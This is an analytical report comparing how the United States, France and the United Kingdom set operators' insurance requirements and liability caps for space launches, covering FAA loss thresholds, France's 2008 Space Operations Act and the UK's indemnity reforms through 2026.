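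The committee's main request was to loosen the threshold for third-party losses from one in ten million to one in a million. It argued that the FAA had never based the stricter figure on actuarial evidence, and quoted the agency's explanation from 1996. Safety rules at federal launch sites already kept the chance of any third-party casualty to about one in a million. The FAA reasoned that with a one-in-a-million threshold, the maximum probable loss would be zero and nobody would have to buy third-party insurance, which Congress could not have wanted. The agency therefore chose a threshold low enough to produce "a reasonable and measurable amount of financial responsibility".

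The committee is right about the history, but actuarial evidence could not have settled the matter. It can help estimate how likely a loss is, but how much of the loss taxpayers should cover is a political choice, which Congress largely left to the regulator. A better argument for the change is that the FAA's original worry may no longer apply. When the committee asked about current missions, the agency replied that a threshold of one in a million was unlikely to reduce their MPLs to almost nothing.

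The committee also relied on the safety record of about 1,000 American launches since 1986, none of which had injured an uninvolved third party. This record is reassuring about safety in general, but it is almost no help in choosing a threshold. By a standard statistical rule, 1,000 launches without an injury are consistent with a true risk as high as about 3 in 1,000. That is 30,000 times the current threshold, so regulators must rely on the model to distinguish a risk of one in a million from one in ten million.

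Another argument was that the FAA already limits the risk from a launch to one in a million for each member of the public, and that the government should bear the financial risk that remains once an operator has met that limit. The committee acknowledged that individual risk and the MPL are different measures. In the earlier example of the 100 people, each person faced the same one-in-a-million risk whether the MPL was $3 million or $300 million.

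The risk to the government also depends on the number of launches. The Department of Transportation expects the FAA to license 10,000 launches and reentries a year by 2035, according to ExecutiveGov's *Sean Duffy Unveils 5 FAA Rules to Streamline Space Licensing*. If each had exactly a one-in-ten-million chance of exceeding its MPL, there would be about a 1 in 1,000 chance each year that at least one did. Under the committee's threshold, the chance would be about 1 in 100. Congress might accept that, but the government could expect to face a bill ten times as often.

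The committee wanted to keep the cost of a casualty at $3 million, although it cited higher figures: an average of $5.2 million for a death in an American general aviation accident, and a statistical value of $7.5 million per life from the Federal Emergency Management Agency in 2020. It answered that neither figure was directly comparable, that the MPL has to cover injuries as well as deaths, and that the rest of the calculation was cautious enough to make up for a low value. But the committee was also asking the FAA to make the rest of the calculation less cautious. It would be better to estimate the cost of a casualty accurately and put any extra caution in the threshold, where people can see it.

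The companies' concern about cost was real. The committee reported that MPLs were often around $100 million, and thought that requiring $300 million to $400 million across the industry would be unreasonable and probably impossible. Insurers and brokers on the committee supported the report, even though lower MPLs would mean less compulsory insurance to sell.

The committee's request for more openness is easier to accept. The FAA had refused it full access to reports from ARCTOS, the contractor behind the main modelling tool, and had not explained why. The committee asked the agency to publish its method, tell each operator which factors most affected its MPL, and pay for an independent review. An operator that knew a particular town accounted for most of its insurance requirement could consider a different route before applying for a licence.

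Some of the other proposals would change who or what counts:

- Invited guests who watch from a hazardous area currently count as ordinary members of the public, even after a safety briefing. The committee wanted a separate threshold for people who knowingly accept the risk.
- The committee wanted the government to take responsibility for claims by its own personnel, because it thought the FAA had misread the statute when it made operators insure them.
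- Space insurance policies exclude nuclear material. The committee asked the government to pay from the first dollar for nuclear damage from payloads that the FAA had approved.

### What the FAA has done since

By September 2025, the FAA had finished evaluating the committee's recommendations and had done its own research on the cost of a casualty. It told GAO that it planned to begin changing the financial responsibility rules in early 2026 and that it needed until April 2026 to coordinate the work across several agencies.

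GAO has closed its recommendation on the FAA's choice of modelling tool. The FAA had been using two, a detailed one called RRAT and a quicker one called RESOLVE, with no written guidance on which to choose. In May 2026 it told GAO that it now preferred RRAT for all launches, partly because RRAT models accidents in more detail and does not produce overly cautious estimates. GAO's recommendations on the thresholds, on direct costs and on consulting the industry about them are still open.

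Both thresholds were still unchanged in the Code of Federal Regulations on 6 August 2026. Since then, the FAA has proposed five other space rules in October, according to ExecutiveGov, and announced three more on 5 November, according to *Cleared For Takeoff* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Wiley Rein. All eight concern licence applications and flight safety, and none would change how much insurance an operator must buy. Some might affect the MPL indirectly, because the FAA bases it on the same flight safety analysis. Wiley Rein expects more changes in a "major regulatory overhaul" planned for 2027, which would be an obvious opportunity to address the thresholds and the $3 million.

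### The United Kingdom's method

The United Kingdom sets launch insurance by the Modelled Insurance Requirement (MIR). Like the MPL, the MIR starts from a risk model of the particular launch, whereas the French system uses a fixed ceiling. Under either the MIR or the MPL, a small rocket flying over open sea should generally need less cover than a large one flying near a city.

Two countries that both use a model can still reach different amounts. For the invented launch, the same simulated accidents produced amounts from nothing to $900 million, depending on the threshold and the cost of a casualty. A floor would raise the amount for a launch with a very low modelled loss, and a ceiling would lower it for one with a very high loss. An MPL from an American licence is therefore a poor guide to the MIR for the same rocket in Britain unless the two calculations use similar thresholds, casualty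 costs, floors and ceilings.

### What a launch model depends on

Both methods can work because a launch has a planned beginning and end, so an analyst can go through the flight moment by moment and ask what might fail. The insurance can have an end date for the same reason. American rules require cover for an orbital launch until at least 30 days after ignition or payload release, whichever is later.

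The analyst also knows where debris could land, because the operator chooses the launch site and route, and physics limits how far debris can travel from a given point on that route. The analyst can therefore count the people and buildings at risk. The operator can reduce that number by flying from somewhere more remote or by keeping people out of hazardous areas.

The third requirement is usable data on failures. No American launch has injured 50 bystanders, so there are no records of such an accident. The model instead breaks the accident into parts that engineers know more about. RRAT bases the probability of each simulated accident on the failure rates of different elements of the rocket, then uses physics to calculate where the debris would fall and whom it would hurt. This method is harder to apply to a new rocket with few flights. Insurers told GAO in 2012 that they expected to charge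 more for newly developed rockets than for established ones.

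## How does France recover its payments from operators?

France's Space Operations Act of 3 June 2008 gives the state an express right of recourse against operators, which United States law lacks. When France has compensated another country under the space treaties, it can claim the money back from the operator, up to a cap of about €60 million for a launch. If victims sue the operator instead, the Act's state guarantee covers what the court awards above the same cap.

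Much of the Act follows *Pour une politique juridique des activités spatiales* (2006), a report by the Conseil d'État, which advises the French government on draft laws. The report found that no statute required companies to get permission to launch from French territory, even though Europe's spaceport, the Guiana Space Centre, is at Kourou in French Guiana. CNES checked the safety of launches there, but its authority to do so came mostly from contracts and international agreements. No statute required operators to insure against harm to third parties either.

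### Who needs an authorisation

Article 2 of the Act, in Légifrance's *LOI n° 2008-518 du 3 juin 2008 relative aux opérations spatiales* (2008), the official text with amendments up to May 2024, requires an authorisation from:

- any operator, whatever its nationality, that launches a space object from French territory or facilities, or brings one back there
- any French operator that launches or lands a space object elsewhere
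- any French citizen or company based in France that procures a launch, and any French operator that controls satellites in orbit.

These are broadly the activities that could make France a launching state. The first rule recently applied to Avio, an Italian company that makes the Vega rocket. According to Chambers' *Space Law 2026*, a guide for practising lawyers, the French economy ministry gave Avio a ten-year licence in August 2025, and Avio operated its first mission from Kourou in May 2026. Although Avio is Italian, France would be liable for an accident because the rocket launches from French territory.

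An operator that goes ahead without authorisation faces a fine of €200,000, which is small compared with the cost of a launch. It also loses both the cap and the state guarantee, which is a more serious penalty. The Conseil d'État recommended this combination as a strong incentive to apply.

### Insurance up to the cap

Article 6 requires operators to have insurance, or another financial guarantee that the authorities accept, for as long as victims could hold them liable. The Conseil d'État suggested that liquid assets or a third party's surety might serve instead of insurance. It also wanted each operation covered separately, because a company that launches ten times creates more risk than one that launches once.

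The required insurance equals the cap on the operator's liability, so an operator with a valid policy has no gap to cover from its own funds between the insurance and the state guarantee.

The policy must also protect the French state, the European Space Agency (ESA) and its member states, and everyone who helped build the space object or took part in the operation. As in the United States, the government is an insured party, so the operator's insurer can pay it. But in France, the state also has recourse against the operator if this fails.

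### The operator's liability to victims

Article 13 makes the operator alone liable to third parties. As under the Liability Convention, the operator is liable even without fault for damage on the ground or in airspace, but only for fault elsewhere. The operator can reduce or escape liability only by proving that the victim was at fault.

The Conseil d'État used a hypothetical accident to illustrate the need for a single defendant. Arianespace, the French launch company, sends up a satellite for the operator Eutelsat. An engine made by Safran fails because of a subcontractor's defective bolt, and the rocket injures someone. Under the old law, the victim could have sued any of the four companies. Under Article 13, the victim can sue only Arianespace, which has insurance and a state guarantee. The Conseil d'État took the idea from nuclear law, which also directs all claims to one operator.

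This arrangement should make insurance cheaper. Without it, four companies that might each have to pay for the same accident would each want cover, in a market with limited capacity. But a foreign court need not follow Article 13 and could still order Safran or the bolt maker to pay, so Parliament extended the state guarantee to them.

Unless it caused the damage intentionally, an operator also stops being liable once it has met all the obligations in its authorisation, or at the latest one year after it should have met them. The state is liable for damage after that. If an operator shuts down a satellite as required and it falls on a house years later, the state pays all the compensation.

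The articles on insurance, liability, recourse and the guarantee still have their 2008 wording, but two later changes affect how they work. An ordinance of February 2022 added Article 13-1, which lets the state and an operator agree to divide liability differently for defence work. Amendments to the definitions, most recently in August 2023, extended the launch phase to include the recovery of reusable rocket parts, so the launch cap applies to damage from a returning booster. The Act also now treats control of a coordinated group of satellites as a single operation, so one authorisation and one cap could apply to a whole constellation.

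### Recourse under Article 14

Article 14 applies once France has paid compensation for damage under the Outer Space Treaty or the Liability Convention. The state "may" then claim against the operator whose activity made France liable. The Conseil d'État had drafted two versions, one that permitted a claim and one that made it automatic, and Parliament chose the first. A government could therefore decide not to pursue an operator, perhaps because the claim would bankrupt the country's only launch company.

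Recourse is meant to limit the burden on public finances, according to the explanation of the government's bill published by the French Sénat. But if France settled a claim without admitting liability, as the Soviet Union did after Cosmos 954, it might struggle to recover the money from the operator. The operator could argue that the payment was a diplomatic gesture, not a debt under the Convention. Article 14 does not resolve this, and it gives the operator no part in negotiating the sum it may have to repay.

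France can claim against the operator only to the extent that the operator's insurance has not already compensated it. Suppose France pays another country €200 million after an authorised launch for which the operator's liability is capped at €60 million. If the insurer pays France €60 million, France bears the other €140 million. If the insurer becomes insolvent after paying €20 million, France can claim €40 million from the operator.

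Once France has received €60 million of its €200 million, the purpose of the law bars it from claiming up to another €60 million from the operator itself. The article's wording does not clearly exclude this second claim, so a lawyer for the state might argue for it. But the European Commission's *Aide d'Etat N 208/2007* (2007), a decision approving the guarantee under EU rules on state aid, describes recourse as limited to the amount the operator has insured. The Conseil d'État also wanted the operator to pay the same whichever way the victims sought compensation, which would not happen if the state could collect the cap twice.

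The most France can recover from an operator depends on when the damage occurred. Article 16 sets a cap for the launch phase, which runs from when the launch becomes irreversible until the satellite separates from the rocket. Article 17 sets a separate cap for everything afterwards, including a return to Earth.

There is no limit in two cases:

- **Intentional fault.** The operator must repay everything if it committed a *faute intentionnelle*. Carelessness is not enough, and Article 14 makes no exception for gross negligence.
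- **No authorisation.** The caps apply only to authorised operations, so an operator without an authorisation owes the full amount.

In a third case, the state cannot claim at all. Article 14 rules out recourse if the damage came from an authorised operation and resulted from "actes visant les intérêts étatiques" (acts aimed at the interests of the state). The Act does not define these acts, but an obvious example would be terrorists sabotaging a rocket to harm France. Lasbordes (2008) proposed the exception in *Amendement n° 11* on behalf of the National Assembly's economic affairs committee, and explained only that the same rules applied to nuclear accidents. The exception seems fair, since an operator can do little about France's enemies and already has to insure against its own accidents.

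Article 14 does not say whether France can still recover its payments from an operator once the state has taken the operator's place under Article 13. The question would arise if the wreck of a properly retired satellite fell on a house abroad and the foreign government claimed under the Convention. France's right of recourse has probably ended by then, because the operator no longer has to carry insurance, and recourse would return to the operator a liability that Parliament had transferred to the state.

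### The state guarantee

Article 15 applies when a victim goes to court instead of asking a government to claim. The state then covers the part of the compensation above the cap, on these conditions:

- A court has ordered the operator to compensate a third party.
- The operation had a French authorisation.
- The operator carried it out from France or another country in the European Union or European Economic Area (EEA), or from facilities under the jurisdiction of one of them.
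- The operator did not commit an intentional fault.

The judgment can come from a French or foreign court. The Conseil d'État rejected an Australian rule that limited the guarantee to judgments by Australian courts, because it would have left operators exposed to judgments in other countries. But Article 15 requires a judgment, so an operator that settles out of court for more than the cap cannot safely assume that the state will pay the excess. American law also accepts settlements that the Secretary of Transportation approves.

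The guarantee covers all third-party damage during the launch phase, including damage in orbit, and extends to the operator's contractors, suppliers and customers. After that phase, it covers only damage on the ground or in airspace. The Conseil d'État thought the danger of a launch justified the wider cover. It also thought a satellite changing orbit later posed no exceptional risk.

The Conseil d'État argued that recourse and the guarantee needed a single cap so that the victim's choice of route would make no financial difference to the operator or the state. Parliament adopted the single cap, but attached different conditions to recourse and the guarantee. In several situations, an operator's bill therefore still depends on what the victim does:

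| Situation | If France pays under the treaties | If a court orders the operator to pay |
|---|---|---|
| Careless accident in an authorised launch from Kourou | Recourse up to the launch cap | State guarantee above the launch cap |
| Careless accident in an authorised launch from outside the EEA | Recourse up to the launch cap | No guarantee |
| Careless collision between satellites after the launch phase | Recourse up to the later cap | No guarantee |
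| Attack on an authorised launch from Kourou, aimed at the state | No recourse | State guarantee above the launch cap |
| Intentional fault by the operator | Unlimited recourse | No guarantee |
| Operation without authorisation | Unlimited recourse | No guarantee |

An operator should worry most about the second and third rows. If a French satellite carelessly destroys a foreign one worth €300 million, the French operator owes at most the later cap if the foreign government claims under the Convention. If the satellite's owner sues, the operator owes the whole €300 million. The Conseil d'État expected victims to prefer the courts, which it considered simpler and less exposed to diplomacy, so a lawsuit may well be more likely than a claim under the Convention.

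In other respects the French guarantee is stronger than the American one. The Act sets no upper limit on what the state may pay, and the Conseil d'État described the guarantee it was proposing as unlimited. Article 15 also has no expiry date, though France promised the European Commission that it would resubmit the guarantee for review within ten years of the law taking effect. Parliament authorised the guarantee in advance through a finance law, whereas an American operator depends on Congress to provide the money.

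### Notice, the defence and the Insurance Code

An operator that is sued must tell the authorities if it might need the guarantee. Under Article 18, the state can then exercise all the rights of the defence in the case. An operator that fails to give notice loses the guarantee.

The Conseil d'État based this procedure partly on ordinary insurance, where a policy often lets the insurer run its customer's defence. Under Article L. 113-17 of the French Insurance Code, an insurer that takes over the defence gives up any ground for refusing payment that it knew about at the time. Article 18 has no equivalent rule for the state, so the state might help defend an operator and still refuse the guarantee later because of an intentional fault.

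The Space Operations Act itself directly links the insurance policy to recourse. Article 6 lets the state benefit from the policy, and Article 14 reduces the state's claim by what it has received. The Insurance Code follows a similar principle for property insurance, where a policyholder cannot recover more than it lost, according to Chambers.

### Where the €60 million comes from

The Act gives no figure for either cap. Each authorisation sets the amount, within a minimum and maximum that Parliament fixes in a finance law. Articles 16 and 17 could not take effect until Parliament passed that law, which it did in the amending budget for 2008.

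The budget bill nearly added a condition withholding the guarantee from an operator that seriously breached the terms of its authorisation, even unintentionally. On behalf of the National Assembly's finance committee, Carrez (2008) proposed deleting that condition in *Amendement n° 56*. It would have widened the gap between the two routes, because a serious breach does not remove the cap on recourse. Article 15 excludes only intentional fault, but it makes the guarantee subject to the terms of the finance law, so an operator needs to check both texts.

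The €60 million figure is older than the Act. Several European governments agreed on terms for the commercial production of the Ariane rocket in a declaration that took effect in 1980 and was renewed in 2001. France undertook to compensate victims of Arianespace's launches, and Arianespace had to reimburse France for up to 400 million francs per launch. That equals €60.98 million, which officials rounded to €60 million. The state also protected Arianespace and its contractors, suppliers and customers from court judgments above that amount. Arianespace took out €60 million of third-party insurance for each launch, although no law required it.

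The declaration therefore had the main parts of the later statute, but covered only one company's rockets. A 2003 agreement with Russia used the same figure for Soyuz launches from Kourou. The Conseil d'État then proposed extending the scheme to all operators and writing €60 million into the Act for every launch from the Guiana Space Centre. Parliament adopted the scheme but left out the figure.

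In practice, the amount stayed the same. *The French Space Operation Act*, a presentation from when officials were still drafting the decrees, gives €60 million as both the limit on recourse and the point where the guarantee starts, and traces the figure to the Arianespace arrangements. In July 2026, Chambers still gave €60 million as the minimum cover for Ariane launches.

### Is a fixed cap better than a calculated one?

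French officials defended a common cap mainly by pointing to the launch site. The Conseil d'État thought that the risk of a launch depended largely on the quality of the site's facilities and the strictness of its safety authority, so every launch from the same site should have the same cap. A common cap would also satisfy the EU rule that the law must treat companies in the same situation equally. Victims had no reason to object, because an unlimited guarantee would pay them whatever the cap.

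The cap also had to be low enough for companies to insure. The Conseil d'État recommended a fairly low cap for the launch phase and a higher one afterwards, when an accident is less likely, so that premiums would be similar in both phases. According to the European Commission, insurers worldwide could cover at most about $500 million of space risk of all kinds per event, and one launch with its satellites could cost about that much. The Commission also called the risk to third parties impossible to quantify.

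That last claim is overstated, since the FAA quantifies the risk for every licence and insurers have to price it. But the American figures are sensitive to the estimates behind them. In the hypothetical launch used earlier to explain the MPL, doubling the estimated probability of one rare accident made the MPL six times as large. A fixed cap avoids arguments about such estimates and lets a company know its insurance requirement years before it has flight data for a new rocket.

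A fixed sum ignores differences between rockets and routes. A small rocket may need less than €60 million of cover and a large one more, even from the same site. The 2016 American MPLs that GAO examined ranged from $10 million to $99 million. Against that range, €60 million is reasonable for a typical launch, but it could be several times what the FAA would require for some launches and well below it for others. Article 16 would let the ministry vary the amount more than it first appears, because it requires the authorisation to take account of the risks and mentions the launch site as only one factor.

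A low cap also costs the state more after a large accident. The Conseil d'État accepted that the guarantee would encourage victims to sue operators under French law, and that public spending would probably be higher than under treaty claims alone. It thought the extra spending was justified to attract private space companies to France, but insisted that France also negotiate agreements to share the cost with other launching states.

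Inflation adds to that cost. The cap has stayed at about €60 million for at least twenty years, and Articles 16 and 17 do not index it to inflation. Even at 2% inflation a year, it would have lost about a third of its real value over that time, and the state would have to cover the difference in a large loss. The ministry can set a higher cap in a new authorisation, but only up to the maximum in the finance law.

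## How did the United Kingdom come to cap what operators owe the government?

The United Kingdom began with an unlimited claim against operators and gave it up in stages, whereas France capped its claim when it first wrote recourse into law. The UK Parliament required a limit in 2015, made it optional for activities under a new Act in 2018, and made it compulsory for those activities too in 2025.

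Section 10 of the *Outer Space Act 1986* originally required anyone carrying on space activities to indemnify the government "against any claims" for damage or loss arising from those activities. The only exceptions were for people acting as employees or agents, and for damage that resulted from the Secretary of State's instructions.

Section 10 did not mention fault, so a careful operator owed as much as a careless one. It also set no maximum. Because the Liability Convention has no ceiling, the United Kingdom could owe another state any amount, and the operator would then owe the United Kingdom the same amount.

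### Why operators could not insure the debt

Insurers sell cover only up to a stated sum, so a British operator could buy a policy for €60 million or €200 million, but none that covered an unlimited promise to pay "any claims". If its satellite fell on a foreign city and did €500 million of damage, an operator with €200 million of insurance would have to pay the British government the other €300 million from its own funds.

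In COVER's *UK govt consults on outer space insurance*, Tony Ballard, a lawyer at Harbottle & Lewis, said that most other countries made operators insure the maximum probable loss but covered the maximum possible loss themselves. A critic in HuffPost's *Space Growth Plans May be Stunted by Risk Issues* drew the same distinction. An insurer can estimate and price the probable loss. British operators had to insure that and also bear the possible loss without limit: "It is all risk-bearing and there is no risk-sharing." The critic wanted Parliament to repeal the indemnity altogether.

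Investors faced the risk that one very unlikely accident could wipe out the company, which could not insure against the whole risk. An authorised French competitor did not face this risk from treaty claims, because its debt to the state was normally capped at the insured amount.

The unlimited indemnity was probably worth less to the government than it appeared, because a company can repay only what it has. The government might have recovered little beyond the insurance money from a small satellite firm, but it could have recovered much more from a large operator with valuable assets. By capping the indemnity, the government therefore gave up money mainly from larger companies, while removing a deterrent to investment in companies of every size.

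### The €60 million cap of 2015

George Osborne, then Chancellor of the Exchequer, promised reform in March 2011, and the government consulted on limiting the indemnity to €60 million for most missions, according to a note on the legal website Mondaq. The change took another four years. The Satellite Finance Network, an industry group, pressed for it throughout, according to a notice from the trade association UKspace, *Advance notification of the introduction of a liability cap* (2015).

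Section 12 of the *Deregulation Act 2015* required licences under the 1986 Act to "specify the maximum amount" of the operator's liability to indemnify the government, and allowed the Secretary of State to add a limit to existing licences. The *Deregulation Act 2015 Explanatory Notes* confirm that the indemnity had no limit until then.

The 2015 Act contains no figure. The government set the limit at €60 million as a matter of policy from 1 October 2015, and regulators could set a different limit for a particular mission. The Civil Aviation Authority (CAA), now the space regulator, says in its *Guidance on insurance requirements and liabilities under the Space Industry Act 2018* (2025) that the €60 million applies to a "standard" mission, meaning a single satellite with an established launcher, a proven design and recognised operating practices. The limit can be higher if the mission is new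 in nature or scale, relies on unproven technology, could lead to unusually large claims, or carries poorly understood risks.

A company with a conventional satellite could therefore predict its cap fairly well, but one trying something new had less certainty, even though it probably depended more on outside investors. Despite this discretion, the law firm Bird & Bird wrote in its *Satellite Bulletin August 2017* that the change gave companies and investors some certainty.

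Regulators could waive the insurance requirement for a low-risk mission, but the operator still had to indemnify the government up to the €60 million cap, according to the government's *Third-party liability insurance requirements and limits of operator liability* (2022). An operator with a waiver saved the premium but had to pay any government claim from its own funds.

### Which Act applies

The government also wanted companies to launch rockets from British soil, which was new for the country. The *Space Industry Act 2018* created a licensing system for launches, spaceports and other space activities in the United Kingdom, and took those activities out of the 1986 Act. The 1986 Act still covers what British people and companies do abroad, as well as licences that operators already held under it.

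One satellite can need a licence under each Act. If a British company buys a launch in India and then controls the satellite from Surrey, it needs a licence under the 1986 Act to buy the launch and another under the 2018 Act to operate the satellite.

The government published the following limits in June 2022, and the CAA gives the same ones on its web page *Liabilities and insurance requirements for missions*. New limits for satellites are due to apply to licence applications received after 1 December 2026.

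| Activity | Act | Operator cap |
|---|---|---|
| Launching from the United Kingdom | 2018 | Set for each launch by the Modelled Insurance Requirement (MIR) |
| Buying a launch from the United Kingdom | 2018 | Same as the launch company's cap, for the launch phase |
| Operating a satellite from the United Kingdom | 2018 | €60 million, or more for a riskier mission |
| Buying a launch abroad | 1986 | €60 million |
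| Operating a satellite from abroad | 1986 | €60 million, or more for a riskier mission |

The government decided against a fixed maximum for launches. It explained in *Commercial spaceflight* (2021) that it expected the MIR to be below €60 million in most cases, and that a limit based on risk would reward companies for launching more safely. It had no evidence yet on where to set a maximum, and planned to reconsider after the first British launches.

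### What operators owe victims and what they owe the state

The 2018 Act creates two separate debts. Section 34 makes the operator liable to victims, and section 36 contains the operator indemnity.

Section 34 lets people of any nationality claim from the operator, without proving fault, for injury or damage in the United Kingdom or its territorial waters, or for damage to an aircraft above them. The 1986 Act had no such rule, so a foreigner whose government claimed under the Liability Convention had an easier case than a British resident, who would have had to prove negligence. The CAA gives equal treatment as the reason for section 34, and adds that members of the public would not have the technical information to prove what went wrong.

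Regulations deny this right to people who take part in a launch, including crew, the operator's own staff at the launch site and emergency workers on duty there, though these people can still sue for negligence. Section 34 also gives no claim to someone whose own negligence contributed to the damage.

Section 36 requires operators to indemnify the government against claims, including claims by other states under the Convention. The indemnity also protects certain public bodies, such as the Health and Safety Executive, and applies whatever the legal basis of the claim. People who launch without a licence owe it too, but spaceports and companies that monitor the flight path do not.

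Both sections can apply to the same loss. A French tourist injured in Scotland could sue the operator under section 34. Alternatively, France could claim compensation from the United Kingdom under the Convention, and the government would then seek repayment from the operator under section 36.

If an operator leaves a dead satellite in orbit, section 36 requires it to indemnify the government for later claims, even after the regulator stops requiring insurance. French law is more favourable to operators on this point, since the state takes over their liability within a year of the date by which they should have met their obligations.

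### The limit, the insurance and the state guarantee

As Parliament first passed it, section 12(2) of the 2018 Act provided that an operator's licence "may specify a limit" on the section 36 debt. Regulation 220 of the Space Industry Regulations 2021 requires the licence to include a limit on claims by victims. In practice the regulator sets both limits at the same amount.

Licence conditions require the insurance. The launch company usually takes out one policy that also protects the government and the other licensed companies, and the CAA expects it to last for at least 30 days after launch. The insured sum is normally equal to the operator cap, as in France. But if insurers cannot provide enough cover, the CAA may set the cap above the insured sum, after checking that the operator could afford the difference.

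Under section 35, the Secretary of State must compensate victims for losses above the operator's limit, and may help an operator when a claim exceeds its insurance. These payments have no maximum. The government could set one by regulation but has no current plan to do so.

This state guarantee is firmer than the American one, which depends on Congress approving the money. British ministers would also have to ask Parliament for funds, through the usual votes on public spending, but the government would already have a legal duty to pay.

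### Why the word "may" troubled the industry

In 2017, while the Bill was still before Parliament, Bird & Bird noticed that it would bring back the unlimited indemnity. The government had capped the indemnity two years earlier, but the new Bill only gave ministers the power to limit it.

In March 2018 the government asked for evidence on the question. Most of the 14 industry respondents wanted limits on what operators owed both the government and third parties, as the law firm CMS reported in *One small step for insurance*. In its *Guidance on liabilities under the Space Industry Act 2018*, written for a 2020 draft of the regulations, the government said the responses lacked the evidence to justify a cap for launches. It had commissioned an independent report, and still had to consider the cost to public finances and the rules on subsidies.

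By September 2021 the government had decided that every licence would limit what the operator owed it. The law still said only that a licence "may" set such a limit. The government kept that wording because only an Act of Parliament could change it, and maintained that a change would make no practical difference to what operators owed. The law firm Wiggin objected that some operator liability still had no guaranteed cap, because the law did not require each licence to limit what the operator owed the government under section 36.

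John Grady, the Labour MP who sponsored the eventual change, told the House of Commons that a policy was not enough because a government can change it much more easily than a statute (Hansard). A company could argue in court that it had a "legitimate expectation" that the policy would continue, but Grady, a former lawyer, warned that such claims were hard to win.

His argument is stronger for future licences than for existing ones. A company with a licence had its limit in writing. But a rocket company needs investors years before it is ready to launch, and until it had a licence it could show them only a government policy.

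It is less clear how much investment was lost to this uncertainty. A speaker in the House of Lords understood that investors were unwilling to back companies with unlimited liability, according to Hansard's *Space Industry (Indemnities) Bill*. In the Commons, Mike Reader MP blamed the uncertainty for "eye-watering premiums" and lost manufacturing contracts, but nobody at the Commons third reading named a contract or an investment that had fallen through.

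### What the 2025 Act changed

Jonathan Lord, then MP for Woking, introduced a Bill to fix the wording, but it ran out of time before the 2024 general election. Grady introduced a very similar one on 16 October 2024 (Westminster Brief, *Space Industry (Indemnities) Act 2025*), and it received Royal Assent on 18 December 2025 (UK Parliament, *Space Industry (Indemnities) Act 2025*).

The Act came into force on 18 February 2026, according to European Spaceflight's *The UK Amends Launch Liability Rules as RFA Prepares for Inaugural Flight*. *UK caps launch liability in timely boost for nascent domestic market*, a SpaceNews story reproduced on isstracker.pl, gives the same date.

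The Act changes two words. Under section 12(2), a licence now "must" specify a limit on what the operator owes the government. In section 36, "any" limit in the licence becomes "the" limit, since there will always be one. The Act limits the operator's indemnity to the government, while the government's own promise to pay above that limit has no maximum. Amanda Martin MP confused the two when she welcomed the Bill as an offer of "limited Government indemnity" to launch companies.

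Sarah Madden, a space lawyer at Winckworth Sherwood, told European Spaceflight that operators now carry a meaningful risk, but one they can insure. Whether they can insure it depends on the size of the limit, which the Act leaves to the regulator and ministers. A licence with a £5 billion limit would satisfy the Act's wording, although no insurer would cover that amount. Investors can be sure that a licence will contain a limit, but the amount still depends on policy.

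The SpaceNews story describes operators as exposed to unlimited liability until February 2026, but the government's policy since 2021 had been to cap operators' liability in every licence. The story also quotes Joanne Wheeler of the law firm Alden as putting the launch cap at €60 million. In the official guidance, that figure is the cap for satellite missions, and the MIR determines the cap for each launch.

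### How an operator loses the cap

An operator under the 2018 Act loses its cap in three situations, set out in regulations 219 to 221 of the 2021 regulations:

- It is liable for gross negligence.
- It is liable for wilful misconduct.
- It caused the damage by failing to comply with its licence conditions, the Act or the regulations.

The third is much wider than anything in French or American law. A French operator keeps its cap unless it acted intentionally, and the American guarantee excludes only wilful misconduct. In Britain, an ordinary mistake could remove the cap if it breached a licence condition and caused the accident. Suppose a licence requires a software check before each launch, an engineer forgets it, and the rocket goes off course because of a fault the check would have found. The operator could owe the whole loss even if no court would call the lapse gross negligence.

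Serious accidents often involve some breach of the rules, and the guidance does not require the breach to be serious, so this exception might apply to many of the cases in which an operator most needs the cap. The 2025 Act did not change this, and section 36 still makes the limit subject to exceptions in regulations. For investors, the exception is probably a greater concern than the word "may".

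The exception can also hurt victims in the United Kingdom. In the same three situations, regulation 221 removes the government's power and duty to pay above the limit. The victims can then claim the full amount from the operator, but they may receive only part of it if the operator goes bankrupt. A foreign state claiming under the Convention would still be entitled to full compensation from the United Kingdom. This is an odd outcome for an Act that was supposed to give people in Britain the same protection as foreigners, and a government would probably come under pressure to pay anyway.

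Section 10 of the amended *Outer Space Act 1986*, by contrast, makes the indemnity subject to the limit in the licence. It contains no list of misconduct, so any exception would have to come from the licence.

### The exposure of public funds

No speaker at the Commons third reading on 4 July 2025 objected that a compulsory cap would expose public funds, though a few discussed how likely the government was to face a claim. Grady pointed to the CAA's safety regulation and to the hundreds of miles of open sea around Shetland. Peter Lamb, the MP for Crawley, put the risk of space debris hitting an individual at less than one in a trillion.

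Lamb's figure is little help in estimating the cost to the Treasury, which depends on the total damage from all licensed activities. It also leaves out collisions between satellites, which he considered a far greater danger.

Mike Kane, the transport minister, defended the cap by arguing that without one, companies and investors might move to places with more favourable rules, such as the United States or France. The comparison with France is fair. American law does not cap what victims can win from an operator, but it also gives the government no express right to reimbursement for treaty claims. American operators were therefore better off than British operators without a cap when it came to what they owed the government, which was the debt Grady's Bill dealt with.

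Only the Conservative spokesman, Jerome Mayhew, complained. He supported the Bill but thought seven years was too long to wait for it. In the Lords, the minister said the Bill met "a key request from the sector", according to Hansard.

The lack of opposition is understandable, because the government was already capping operators' liability in every licence and the Bill added almost nothing to what taxpayers might have to pay. The size of the cap matters much more to taxpayers, and the government can change it without an Act. When a department takes on a possible cost of more than £300,000 without specific authority in a statute, it normally sends Parliament a formal notice (a departmental minute) and waits fourteen sitting days for objections. Ministers used this procedure in November 2026 for a much larger change.

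### The reforms of 2026

The government announced new limits for satellite operators on 8 September 2026, in its response to the UK Space Agency's *Consultation on Orbital Liabilities, Insurance, Charging and Space Sustainability* (2023). The default cap will be £50 million, about the same as the old cap of €60 million. Meeting one of two criteria lowers it to £20 million, and meeting both lowers it to £0. The first criterion is completing the agency's cyber and physical security assessments. The second concerns how the operator educates itself about space sustainability, which includes avoiding debris.

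The first Act required operators to reimburse the government in full, but forty years later an operator with a £0 cap doesn't have to reimburse it at all. The government will also waive liability and insurance for missions to the Moon and for missions that service, assemble or manufacture things in orbit. The September announcement offered this to missions launched "before 2030", but the minute of 12 November extends it to the end of 2030.

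The two criteria seem only loosely connected to the risk of a claim. A security assessment could make it harder for someone to hijack a satellite, but learning about sustainability does not prove that an operator will avoid collisions. The government may adopt other criteria in late 2027 or early 2028.

The UK Space Agency's *Written ministerial statement on laying the departmental minute* estimates that the changes could add at most £50 million to the government's bill for any one claim, because the government already had to pay for losses above the old cap. The expected cost is about £700,000 a year, plus £900,000 a year if the operator of a large constellation applies. If every claim cost the government the full £50 million, £700,000 a year would equal one claim about every 70 years.

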